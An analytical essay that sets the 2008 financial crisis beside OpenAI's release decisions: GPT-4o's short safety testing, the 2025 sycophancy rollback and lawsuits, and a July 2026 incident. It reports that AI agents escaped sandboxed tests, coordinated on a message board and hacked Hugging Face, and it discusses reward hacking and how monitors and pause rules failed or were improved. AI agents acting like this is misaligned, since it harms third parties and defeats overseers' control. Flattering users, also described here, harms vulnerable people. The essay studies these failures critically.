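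AIG's unit fits this account. Its London operation paid bonuses from a fixed share of new earnings, and Cassano decided how to divide them. In later years, his own pay was sometimes double that of AIG's chief executive.

Citigroup, which also lost heavily, paid the traders on its CDO desk for generating deals, even if those deals later lost money. An internal document described the conflict of interest. The bank had promised to buy certain CDO debt if nobody else would, and the traders gained by charging too little for this promise because it helped them sell more CDOs. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Citigroup could claw back pay in narrow circumstances but never did, despite its enormous losses.

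The top five executives at each of the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers had turned large amounts of performance pay into cash before the banks collapsed in 2008, according to *The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010). The paper added up what they had taken out between 2000 and 2008, and concluded that press reports were wrong in largely assuming the executives had been ruined. Its findings counter the usual objection that the people at the top lost fortunes too.

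A large loss when a bank collapses does not show that an executive's incentives were sound beforehand. Suppose an executive collects $10m a year in bonuses and share sales for eight years, with $4m of it each year coming from the extra risks the bank is taking. The bank then collapses, and the executive's remaining shares, once worth $60m, become worthless. Newspapers report the $60m loss, but the executive has already taken out $80m, including $32m from the extra risk. A selfish executive who understood all this at the start would have accepted the gamble as long as the chance of collapse was below 32/60, or 53%.

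It doesn't show that they were bad, either. We would need to know what the real executives would have earned at a more cautious bank to tell whether they gained from taking more risk. Bebchuk and colleagues studied two banks, both of which had failed, so their totals cannot show whether executives at safer banks cashed out just as much. People also sell shares for ordinary reasons, such as not wanting all their savings in one company.

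### What insiders did with their own money

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011), in *Bank CEO incentives and the credit crisis*, compared banks by their chief executives' incentives before the crisis and their performance during it. Banks whose chiefs shared more of their shareholders' gains and losses did no better, and there was some evidence that they did worse. They should have done better if badly designed pay caused the losses. Banks that paid their chiefs more in stock options, or a larger fraction in cash bonuses, did not do worse.

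The chief executives also did not reduce their shareholdings before or during the crisis, so they lost a great deal of money. In a 2009 version of the paper, Fahlenbrach and Stulz reported no sign that the executives had hedged their shares.

This is strong evidence against the idea that bank chiefs saw the crash coming and left their shareholders to take the losses, but weaker evidence against the idea that pay encouraged tail risk. Shareholders may want tail risk too if creditors or taxpayers will bear part of the loss. A chief executive whose interests match the shareholders' then has a reason to take bets that are good for the bank but bad for society. That could explain why banks did worse when their chief executives' interests were closer to those of shareholders. The study also covers only chief executives, and the traders on Citigroup's CDO desk had quite different incentives.

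Keeping one's shares is also an imperfect sign of confidence. A chief executive who suddenly sells a large holding may alarm investors and cause the price fall the sale was meant to avoid. A mid-level banker, by contrast, can sell a house without anyone drawing conclusions about the bank.

*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested what mortgage insiders believed by examining their personal home purchases and sales. It compared mid-level managers who worked on turning mortgages into securities with control groups who had no special knowledge of the mortgage business. Managers who knew in 2004–06 that house prices were about to crash should have sold, or at least put off buying.

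On average they did neither. They increased their exposure to housing by buying second homes and moving to more expensive ones, and differences in interest rates and other loan terms did not explain this. The pattern was stronger in Southern California, where the bubble was bigger, than around New York. The managers' homes were also significantly worse investments. In a 2012 draft of the paper, Cheng and colleagues found that real estate lawyers had done better with their homes than the mortgage managers.

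This seems the best evidence that the insiders were sincere, because no bonus depended on buying a second home and the buyer bore much of the loss. But people also buy houses to live in, and a banker with a large bonus may want a bigger house whatever prices are going to do. An average can also hide a few people like Park who did have doubts. And mid-level managers did not decide how much mortgage risk their firms would hold.

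The finding also does not show where the beliefs came from. Cheng, Raina and Xiong point to theories in which wishful thinking spreads through a firm and people avoid learning what they would rather not know. Someone whose bonus depends on mortgage deals has a good reason not to look closely at mortgages. Pay might therefore have caused the false beliefs, in which case pay and belief are not fully separate explanations.

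### A model of neglected risk

Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2012), in *Neglected Risks, Financial Innovation and Financial Fragility*, show that a crisis can happen even if nobody has bad incentives. They change two assumptions in a standard model of finance, so that investors want safe investments and ignore certain unlikely outcomes altogether. Banks may ignore them too.

Suppose a bank sells a bond that pays $100 if national house prices rise or stall, and $50 if they fall. The chance of a fall is 2%, so the bond pays $99 on average. Investors who never consider a fall will pay $100, as they would for a perfectly safe bond. They overpay by only $1, but because the bond looks safe and many people want safe investments, banks can sell an enormous number of these bonds.

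Then bad news reminds investors that house prices can fall nationally. A buyer who cared only about the average payoff would still pay $99 for a bond, but the bondholders wanted no risk at all, and many of them try to sell at once. Few buyers want that many risky bonds, so the price can fall far below $99. A small error about probability has led to a large loss because it encouraged banks to create so many bonds.

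*Neglected Risks: The Psychology of Financial Crises*, a later paper by Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, models why people come to ignore such outcomes. In the model, a run of good news makes a good state of the world seem typical, so investors give too little weight to other possibilities. A few bad reports do not change their minds, but once enough accumulate, beliefs shift suddenly and a crisis follows.

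Models like these show that neglect could produce a crisis, but they assume the neglect without testing for it. Market prices provide some support for the assumption. The investor John Paulson, whose fund made a fortune from the crash, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that merely flat house prices would have wiped out the BBB-rated slices of mortgage securities, and that insurance against this was very cheap at the time. Sellers who had considered flat house prices should have charged more. But sellers who knew the danger and expected their bonuses before the crash might have charged the same low price. The inquiry also had more reason to interview investors who turned out to be right than those who had bet against housing too early and given up.

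### Citigroup and the music

Bankers might have had accurate beliefs and still felt unable to stop. Charles Prince, Citigroup's chief executive, gave the most famous statement of this view in a July 2007 interview with the *Financial Times*, quoted in Time: "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance." Prince expected things to get "complicated" when the money stopped flowing, but Citigroup was not pulling back.

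Prince was talking about lending to private equity firms that buy companies with borrowed money, though people often quote the remark as a confession about mortgages. He told the inquiry this in 2010, and said he had asked regulators to curb risky lending (The Irish Times (2010)). Such a request would fit the competition explanation, but by 2010 Prince had a strong motive to say he had made it. In the 2007 interview he had also expected money to remain so plentiful that the trouble in subprime mortgages would not stop the boom in buyout lending.

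On mortgages, by contrast, Prince testified that hearing about $40bn of AAA-rated securities on a $2 trillion balance sheet "would not in any way have excited my attention" (HousingWire). Regulators later found that the size of Citigroup's CDO holdings had surprised many of its senior managers and directors. If Prince did not know about the risk, he could not have been taking it reluctantly to keep up with rivals. He left in November 2007, after $11bn of new write-downs (CNNMoney).

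The evidence of competition is better at lower levels. When AIG's unit told banks that it would stop insuring subprime CDOs, an investment banker told Park that plenty of others would take its place. The banker was roughly right, because banks such as Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS went on making CDOs and kept more of the top claims themselves. Citigroup kept some that it could have sold only at a loss. It was doing more than defending its position, since it rose from fourteenth to second among the banks that created CDOs.

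AIG's decision to stop therefore did little to slow the market, but AIG itself would have had fewer bad contracts to pay for if the unit had stopped a year earlier. PIMCO, one of the country's largest investment managers, decided not to manage any new CDOs, partly because the quality of mortgage securities was falling. An executive at a rival, Maxim Group, called leaving a profitable business for moral reasons "a cop-out". All eight of Maxim's mortgage CDOs later defaulted on payments to investors or fell to junk ratings.

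Firms could leave the mortgage-securities business, although they had to give up fees. Unlike in the worked example about a risky AI release, the firms that stayed bore much of the loss themselves. If their managers had understood this, competition alone would hardly have persuaded them to keep so much of the risk. Competition probably did more damage by making doubters easy to ignore.

### Banks that lost money in both crises

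If managers lost money because they misjudged the odds, a bad crisis should have taught them something. Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2012) tested this in *This Time Is the Same* by comparing how banks' shares performed in the 1998 crisis and in the much larger one ten years later. Banks that learned from 1998 should have done relatively better the second time. If each crisis is unique, a bank's share performance in 1998 should not predict its performance in the later crisis.

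Banks that did worse in the 1998 crisis also did worse in 2007–2008. The NBER's *Bank Performance in 1998 Explains Performance during the Recent Crisis*, which covers some 347 banks, reports that for each percentage point of share value a bank lost in 1998, it lost a further 0.66 points a year between July 2007 and December 2008. A bank's performance in 1998 was as important a predictor as how much it had borrowed just before the second crisis. It also helped to predict which banks would fail, according to Freeman News' *Research Notes* (2012). Hedge funds show a similar pattern across the same two crises.

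Keeping the same chief executive did not explain the result. Something about the bank itself persisted, perhaps its attitude to risk or the kind of business it did. Banks that relied more on short-term funding, borrowed more and grew faster were more likely to do badly in both crises.

This is a problem for a simple version of the belief explanation, in which managers underrate a disaster only until they have lived through one. But the 1998 crisis was much smaller, and a bank that survived it could have concluded that its business was sturdy, as an investor in Lo's imaginary put-selling fund might have done. A bank could also have recognised the danger but found it too expensive to change. The share prices are consistent with both possibilities. Like the hedge fund comparison, this one leaves out any bank that did not survive until the second crisis.

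### Remedies for each cause

If pay was the main cause, firms should defer bonuses for longer and reclaim them when losses appear. Bhagat and Bolton (2011) observe that American and European governments based their post-crisis pay rules on this diagnosis. But tying pay more closely to the share price would not be enough, since the chief executives whose incentives were best aligned with shareholders' interests did no better. Their pay would also have to fall when creditors and taxpayers lose money. And a clawback doesn't change behaviour if the firm never uses it, as was the case at Citigroup.

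If the managers sincerely believed they were safe, the threat of losing a bonus would have done little, because they would not have expected to lose it. Cassano saw no realistic way to lose a dollar. AIG might have done better if it had been required to work out what would happen if house prices fell nationally and every customer asked for collateral in the same week. Someone would also have had to listen to Park's group, which had checked what was in the pools and found the problem with a few weeks of ordinary research.

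When firms compete, a rule needs to apply to all of them, including rivals that are different kinds of company. AIG was an insurer that sold credit default swaps, which work much like insurance, but state insurance regulators had no authority over the unit that sold them.

The evidence suggests that firms kept so much mortgage risk mainly because they misjudged it, and that pay and competition made the mistake easier to sustain. Regulators can act without fully settling the question by making firms fund more of their risky holdings with shareholders' money. A firm that knowingly gambles then has more to lose, a firm that misjudges the risk can absorb larger losses, and rivals face the same cost. The persistence study also supports this approach, because regulators can measure borrowing, short-term funding and growth without knowing what anyone believes.

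It is difficult to decide how much capital a bank needs. Before the crisis, banks could use their own models to set the capital requirement for securities they held for trading. Citigroup concluded that it needed practically no capital for the top claims on some CDOs, because their prices had hardly moved. Its regulators could have overruled it, but many of them shared its view of the risk. When supervisors warned banks about complex financial products, they left out mortgage securities and CDOs, which they thought were well understood.

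## OpenAI's release of GPT-4o and its 2025 update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and withdrew the update within days. The update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning inclined to flatter users and agree with them. A year earlier, OpenAI had launched GPT-4o after a week of safety testing, which some employees thought was too short. Plaintiffs in dozens of lawsuits now accuse the company of releasing a dangerous product. OpenAI's own account of the 2025 update shows how it weighed a measurable benefit against a harm it couldn't measure.

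### One week of testing in May 2024

In 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would test new models for dangers such as helping people build bioweapons. It also set up a "preparedness" team to study catastrophic risks, which it defined as those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or kill or severely harm many people. GPT-4o was the first major opportunity to use the team's testing protocol.

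OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date for GPT-4o, and testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees, according to a July 2024 Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal. The company invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the newspaper anonymously. Jan Leike, who had helped lead a team working on the dangers of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a former research engineer, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work, but he had left in February, so his remark is weak evidence about this launch.

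OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, although the launch had been stressful. A member of the preparedness team said that a week was enough to complete the tests but that the timing had been "squeezed". The team had rehearsed and booked human evaluators in several cities. In April it had also agreed with OpenAI's leaders that, if the tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

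The fallback plan is the best point in OpenAI's favour, because managers could have accepted a bad result without missing their release date and so had less reason to explain one away. But the plan did not allow more time to find one. The team warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the risk scores and advises the leaders, that there would be little time to analyse the scores.

Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass. A company that rushes a test and gets the result it expected can easily conclude that a week is long enough, much as NASA took each successful flight as a reason to accept more O-ring damage. OpenAI did promise to allow more time in future.

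More time for the same tests would probably not have prevented the harm the lawsuits describe. The preparedness team was testing for catastrophic risks, and the lawsuits are mostly about what ChatGPT told individual people over weeks or months of conversation.

### How the April 2025 update passed its checks

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers to prompts and adjusting the models to produce more answers like those that score well. The scores combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For the April 2025 update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

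Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, says the new signal and several other changes probably weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone, but together they produced a model that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

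OpenAI's automated tests of the update's abilities and behaviour generally gave good results. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, although the company also tested answers to questions about subjects like suicide and health. It then ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new model and staff compared that group's ratings and habits with those of other users. The people who tried the model seemed to like it.

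Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, reported that the update "felt" slightly off. Some worried about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but its launch process did not test for it. Bank supervisors had a similar gap when they left mortgage securities out of their warnings.

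OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good figures because of a few people's negative impressions. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, staff could see a problem with the model's behaviour, and that night they changed its standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could withdraw the update this quickly only because it ran the model on its own computers, whereas AIG could not take back the swaps it had sold. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even in a few days the update reached a huge number of people.

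### Why a user test can miss a severe harm

Suppose a company gives an update to 50,000 users and leaves another 50,000 on the old model. Each user rates one answer. The update raises the share of favourable ratings from 80% to 81%, but also seriously harms one user in 100,000 each week.

The company will see the benefit clearly, because a one-point gain is about four times the standard error. It will probably not see the harm, because the expected number of victims in the test is 0.5 and there is a 61% chance that there are none. If the company then releases the update to 500 million people, it will harm about 5,000 of them every week.

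A bigger test would help, but perhaps not much. By the rule of three, the company would need to test 300,000 users and find no cases to rule out a rate above one in 100,000. This assumes someone would recognise a case. A person with a delusion may give a thumbs-up to an answer that confirms it, and the company would count that harmful answer as a good one.

Some users will also be in crisis whichever model they use. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, a group of 50,000 will contain about 75 of them. That number will typically vary by eight or nine by chance, so nobody could detect half an extra case. To find a harm like this before release, a company has to test for it directly, for example by writing conversations in which a user is in danger and checking how the model replies.

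### A small share of 800 million people

The figure of 0.15% is OpenAI's own. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that this share of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by then, as Dataconomy (2025) reported, so the number of people is

0.0015 × 800 million = 1.2 million a week.

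OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap.

These estimates don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, because many users were presumably in distress before they opened it, and it may have helped some of them. The estimates are also uncertain, because a detector for something rare produces many false alarms. Wrongly flagging one ordinary user in 1,000 would add about 800,000 people to the count.

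To estimate the harm, we would need to know how often ChatGPT replies badly to these people. OpenAI said that an update to its newer model, GPT-5, had cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65%, but it did not publish the rate itself. If 1% of the 1.2 million had been getting a harmful reply, 12,000 people a week would have received one before the update and 4,200 after it. So even if these conversations are "extremely rare", as OpenAI says, harmful replies could still reach thousands of people a week.

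### What the lawsuits allege

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine filed the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI, over the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam. According to Edelson PC (2026), the family's law firm, the complaint alleges that GPT-4o made Adam psychologically dependent on it, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Adam died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the sycophantic update that OpenAI withdrew, so if the allegations are true, the fault existed before that update.

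Seven more suits, filed in November, allege that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and manipulative (Fortune, 2025). A later complaint, Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, facing competition from other AI companies, personally overruled the safety team and cut months of testing to one week. Florida sued in June 2026 and made a similar allegation about Altman, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*.

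The Washington Post had reported that testing lasted a single week and that OpenAI's leaders set the launch date, but it had not reported that Altman overruled anyone. The Lines complaint quotes the same anonymous remark about the launch party, so it does not independently confirm the newspaper's story.

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. Their main charge is that OpenAI presented its products as safe, particularly to parents, when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also allege that OpenAI rushed out successive releases with too little testing, used sycophancy to keep people engaged,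 and collected children's data without proper consent.

OpenAI says it has built protections for teenagers into ChatGPT and works with outside experts. According to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), the company wants to work with the states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". Managers who felt trapped by competition would ask for industry-wide policies, but a company might also ask for them because eight states had just sued it.

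OpenAI has argued in court that ChatGPT is a service, not a product (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). The distinction matters because strict product liability can require a company to pay for harm from a defect even if it took reasonable care. Courts have usually treated software as a service (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). The families reply that OpenAI's design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, are defects. In a separate case over a shooting at Florida State University, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

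No court has yet decided whether ChatGPT is a product, whether it caused any of the deaths, or whether OpenAI was at fault. By December 2026, one judge in San Francisco was handling 33 coordinated suits. Other rulings have been preliminary. The Daily Journal reported that a federal judge refused to put a wrongful-death suit on hold for the California cases. A California judge temporarily ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)).

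### Neglect or knowing acceptance

The plaintiffs say OpenAI's leaders knowingly accepted the risk, releasing GPT-4o despite the warnings they had heard in order to stay ahead of rivals. OpenAI's account of the 2025 update describes something closer to neglect. The company says it expected a fairly subtle change and did not announce it in advance.

For the 2025 update, neglect seems more likely. A vague sense that a model is "slightly off" is a much weaker warning than Boisjoly's memo about the O-rings or Park's objections at AIG. OpenAI had a motive to present its decision as an honest mistake, but it volunteered that it had launched despite its testers' doubts, which helps its critics. The evidence about May 2024 is thinner because it is mainly anonymous interviews and untested allegations. Internal messages could settle much of this if the lawsuits make them public.

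A September 2026 lawsuit over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, alleges that officials responsible for OpenAI's public relations overrode the safety team's recommendation to report the shooter's ChatGPT account to the authorities. OpenAI disputes this description of its decision (OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026)).

### How far the comparison with finance goes

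A chatbot may rarely harm any one user, but the total harm across all users is steady from week to week, unlike the losses of a fund that sells crash protection. In the example of an update that harms one user in 100,000, the number of victims would be within about 150 of 5,000 in most weeks if the cases are independent. A company that looked for them could learn the rate within weeks, whereas Lo's investor would need centuries of records.

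The GPT-4o case is useful evidence about how OpenAI decides on a release, but poor evidence about whether it underrates true tail risks. OpenAI measured the benefit through ratings and usage, had no measure of the harm, and gave good figures more weight than the doubts of people who had examined the model closely. Citigroup made a similar mistake when it concluded from stable prices that it needed almost no capital for its safest-looking CDO claims. A company that decides this way could also miss a catastrophic risk if it had no test for it.

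The remedies differ more. A developer can limit a harm that accumulates gradually by monitoring a released model and withdrawing it if necessary, though some people may already have suffered. That approach is useless if a single user has already obtained what they need to make a bioweapon. Liability is also more likely to work for gradual harm. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18bn settlement over children's safety on its social networks, so a rich company can be made to pay for harm on this scale. But even a company worth more than the damages can give them less weight if it would pay them much later. More than two years after GPT-4o's launch, the courts have not decided whether OpenAI owes anything.

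### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unhealthy personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. This second commitment would have applied to the April decision.

The evidence on whether the change lasted is mixed. OpenAI added emotional reliance, psychosis and mania to its standard safety tests only in October 2025, after releasing GPT-5. It then tested the August version of GPT-5 and a newer version on deliberately difficult conversations. The table shows the share of replies that met OpenAI's standards.

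| Subject of the conversations | August 2025 version | October 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |
| Psychosis, mania and related problems | 27% | 92% |

The August version did best on suicide and self-harm, the only one of the three subjects that OpenAI had long included in its standard tests. This is consistent with the company fixing the problems it measures. But OpenAI picked conversations that its models were likely to handle badly, so the three subjects may not be equally hard, and the low scores don't mean that ChatGPT failed this often in ordinary use.

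OpenAI designed and ran these tests itself. Clinicians who compared the October version with GPT-4o found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers, a smaller but still substantial improvement. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

Better scores show that OpenAI improved the model, but not that OpenAI would now stop a popular release. One of the San Francisco suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, a year after the sycophantic update. It alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death and did not end the conversation when he asked whether he should kill himself. If that is true, the newer safeguards failed at least once, although a single case is little evidence of how often they fail.

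The best evidence would be a launch that OpenAI had delayed because its testers disliked a model that users loved. OpenAI describes no such delay in its October 2025 account. The pauses that followed its July 2026 security incident are a more direct test of whether it will stop for a danger it cannot fully measure.

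## OpenAI's July 2026 security incident and the pauses that followed

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble since May, and twice they investigated and then let the tests continue. After the break-in, the company paused part of its training for two weeks, and it paused again in September when another model got out. It published a detailed timeline, so outsiders can compare its responses to the early warnings and to the break-in.

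### How the models reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models ran as agents that could each take many steps on their own towards a goal. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment with no internet access. Most of the trouble came from a research model that the company never intended to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which it already sold.

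Some of the test's 898 tasks may have had no solution, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. Agents that got stuck began looking for the answers instead. They left notes for one another in a shared internal system, used it to reach the internet, and guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied some of its private code. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and they counted about 1,200 agents on the improvised message board, 700 of which joined the attack. The agents' test scores did not improve as a result, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

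### Eight weeks of warnings

The agents left their first note on 12 May and had reached the internet by 26 May. Around then, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and going online without permission. The leaders responsible for handling security incidents did not learn what this meant until much later, and OpenAI did not explain why in its August reports.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about unusual activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to the cybersecurity test and found that agents were using the shared system as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. Agents had taken administrator control of the shared system the day before.

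The agents then sent the system so much traffic that it crashed late on 4 July. The next day responders found the unauthorised administrator access, took the system offline, closed the routes they knew about and rebuilt the system. The rebuild wiped the message board by chance. OpenAI reported that the leaders in charge did not know about the board, although one team had seen it in May and responders had found it on 27 June. Tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC, according to OpenAI's log, agents were back on the internet, and that afternoon they had a new message board.

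Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the intruder had affected its data. On 19 July another alert, about OpenAI's own network, led OpenAI staff to the agents, and the staff began shutting down the tests. They connected the agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July and disclosed the connection the next day. OpenAI took eight days from the start of the break-in to notice what its agents were doing.

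This account of the earlier warnings comes from OpenAI alone, because the company asked METR and Redwood to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted.

### Safeguards missing from the tests

OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its public models from helping with cyberattacks. This was reasonable as long as the sandbox held, because a model that refuses to attack cannot be tested on how well it attacks. The agents also ran without the standing instructions and automatic reviewers that OpenAI uses in its products. In a later experiment, the company found that the ordinary ChatGPT setup could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside its task.

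The purpose of the test does not explain why nobody was monitoring it properly. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag suspicious behaviour. It used them on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. A monitor that only observes does not make a model worse at hacking, so OpenAI could have used one and still measured the same ability.

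OpenAI explains that it had concentrated on the uses it considered most dangerous. Expense may also have been a reason, although the company does not give it as one. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the wider monitoring it has since introduced uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

OpenAI estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved the monitors it used in its investigation after learning what these agents had done. Alerts also help only if staff act on them. Staff investigated the 27 June alert, which came two weeks before the breach, but let the test continue.

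### Normalised, or clear only in hindsight

The decision of 27 June looks a lot like the ones Vaughan found in NASA's records. Staff noticed something that should not have been happening, analysed it and judged it acceptable. The restart on 7 July is similar, since OpenAI repaired the flaw it had found and carried on.

Cheating by models was also familiar. OpenAI describes reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, as a common problem it constantly works to fix. People who watch models take shortcuts every week could easily see an improvised message board as another shortcut, much as NASA's engineers got used to erosion in the O-rings.

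But NASA's precedents built up over years, whereas the whole sequence at OpenAI took eight weeks. The leaders who handled the July crash do not seem to have relied on the June decision, because they did not know about the message board. This is closer to the Presidential Commission's finding that the people who decided to launch Challenger were unaware of what others in the organisation already knew. Vaughan could distinguish reliance on precedent from lack of information at NASA by reading years of internal paperwork. Doing the same for OpenAI would require evidence of its employees' reasoning, but *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticises OpenAI's report for including essentially none.

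OpenAI judged the warnings slightly differently in two documents it published on the same day. It wrote in its technical report that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the summary that they "should" have.

The signals were arguably clear only afterwards. A note from one agent asking others for a missing file looks trivial, and security teams get many alerts that come to nothing. OpenAI also considers this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking anyone without authorisation, so the responders on 27 June had no earlier one to compare it with.

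On the other hand, OpenAI was running these tests because it thought its models might be good at breaking into computers. The agents had also crossed explicit boundaries by going online and communicating when they were meant to be isolated. This was better evidence than the GPT-4o testers' sense that a model was slightly off.

A warning doesn't have to be clear to justify a cheap precaution. Suppose that stopping a test for a day costs c = $100,000, and that a serious incident would cost L = $50m in repairs and delays. (Both figures are invented, since OpenAI has not published any.) If stopping would prevent the incident, it is worthwhile whenever the probability p of an incident satisfies

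p > c/L = 0.2%.

Staff should then stop the test even if they expect 99 in 100 such alerts to be false alarms. Responders who had just found supposedly isolated agents communicating with one another could hardly have been 99.8% sure that nothing serious would follow.

They may have underestimated L instead. If the responders believed that the sandbox would hold, they were weighing the risk of problems on OpenAI's own network, not of an attack on another company. In that case, the most damaging failure was the one in May, because the team that saw an agent on the internet already had evidence that the sandbox did not hold, and the people deciding in June needed it.

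OpenAI did stop in another case. In July it described a different internal model, built to work for very long periods, that kept looking for ways to act outside its sandbox when earlier models would have given up. According to the company's account, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, staff monitoring the model noticed the problem, paused access, wrote new tests and restored access with stronger safeguards. So the company didn't always tolerate this behaviour, and it handled the problem much better where somebody had been watching for it.

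Hindsight probably makes the notes from May look more ominous than they were, but that is a poor excuse for the decision of 27 June. The decision looks like neglect rather than knowing acceptance of the risk, because OpenAI would have lost very little by stopping one test and there is no sign that anyone thought an attack was likely and went ahead anyway.

### The August pause and the new rules on stopping

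OpenAI first halted work with its most capable models in any research run that could execute code or use the internet. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model behind the attack. It then paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), the pause covered only some aspects of training.

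OpenAI also changed its rules on who may stop a run. Its monitors must now cover all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most severe alerts, the system pages safety, security and research staff at any hour. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It has promised clearer rules on who can approve a restart, and it is working on software that would end a test if nobody answers the page.

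In June the test continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule, a similar alert that the system rated as severe would stop the test unless somebody could show that the alert was harmless.

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the extra security work, but gave no dollar figure. The delays affected future models, so this is better evidence that the company will postpone research than that it will give up sales.

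### The September pause

On 20 September an agent training on a search task got around its network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later, but they took two and a half hours to end the run, according to 吴 (2026), in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) attributes the delay to a failed "kill switch". OpenAI had cut its detection time for escapes from days to minutes, but had made much less progress on stopping them.

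On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had paused training and testing of its most advanced models, as well as any use of them with tools. It did not restart the affected run. ChatGPT and the company's other public services continued as normal, as 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reported.

This second pause is the best evidence that OpenAI had learned something rather than grown used to escapes. The agent had done nothing worse than consult a chatbot, and OpenAI considered the event less serious than the one in July, but it still stopped its most advanced work.

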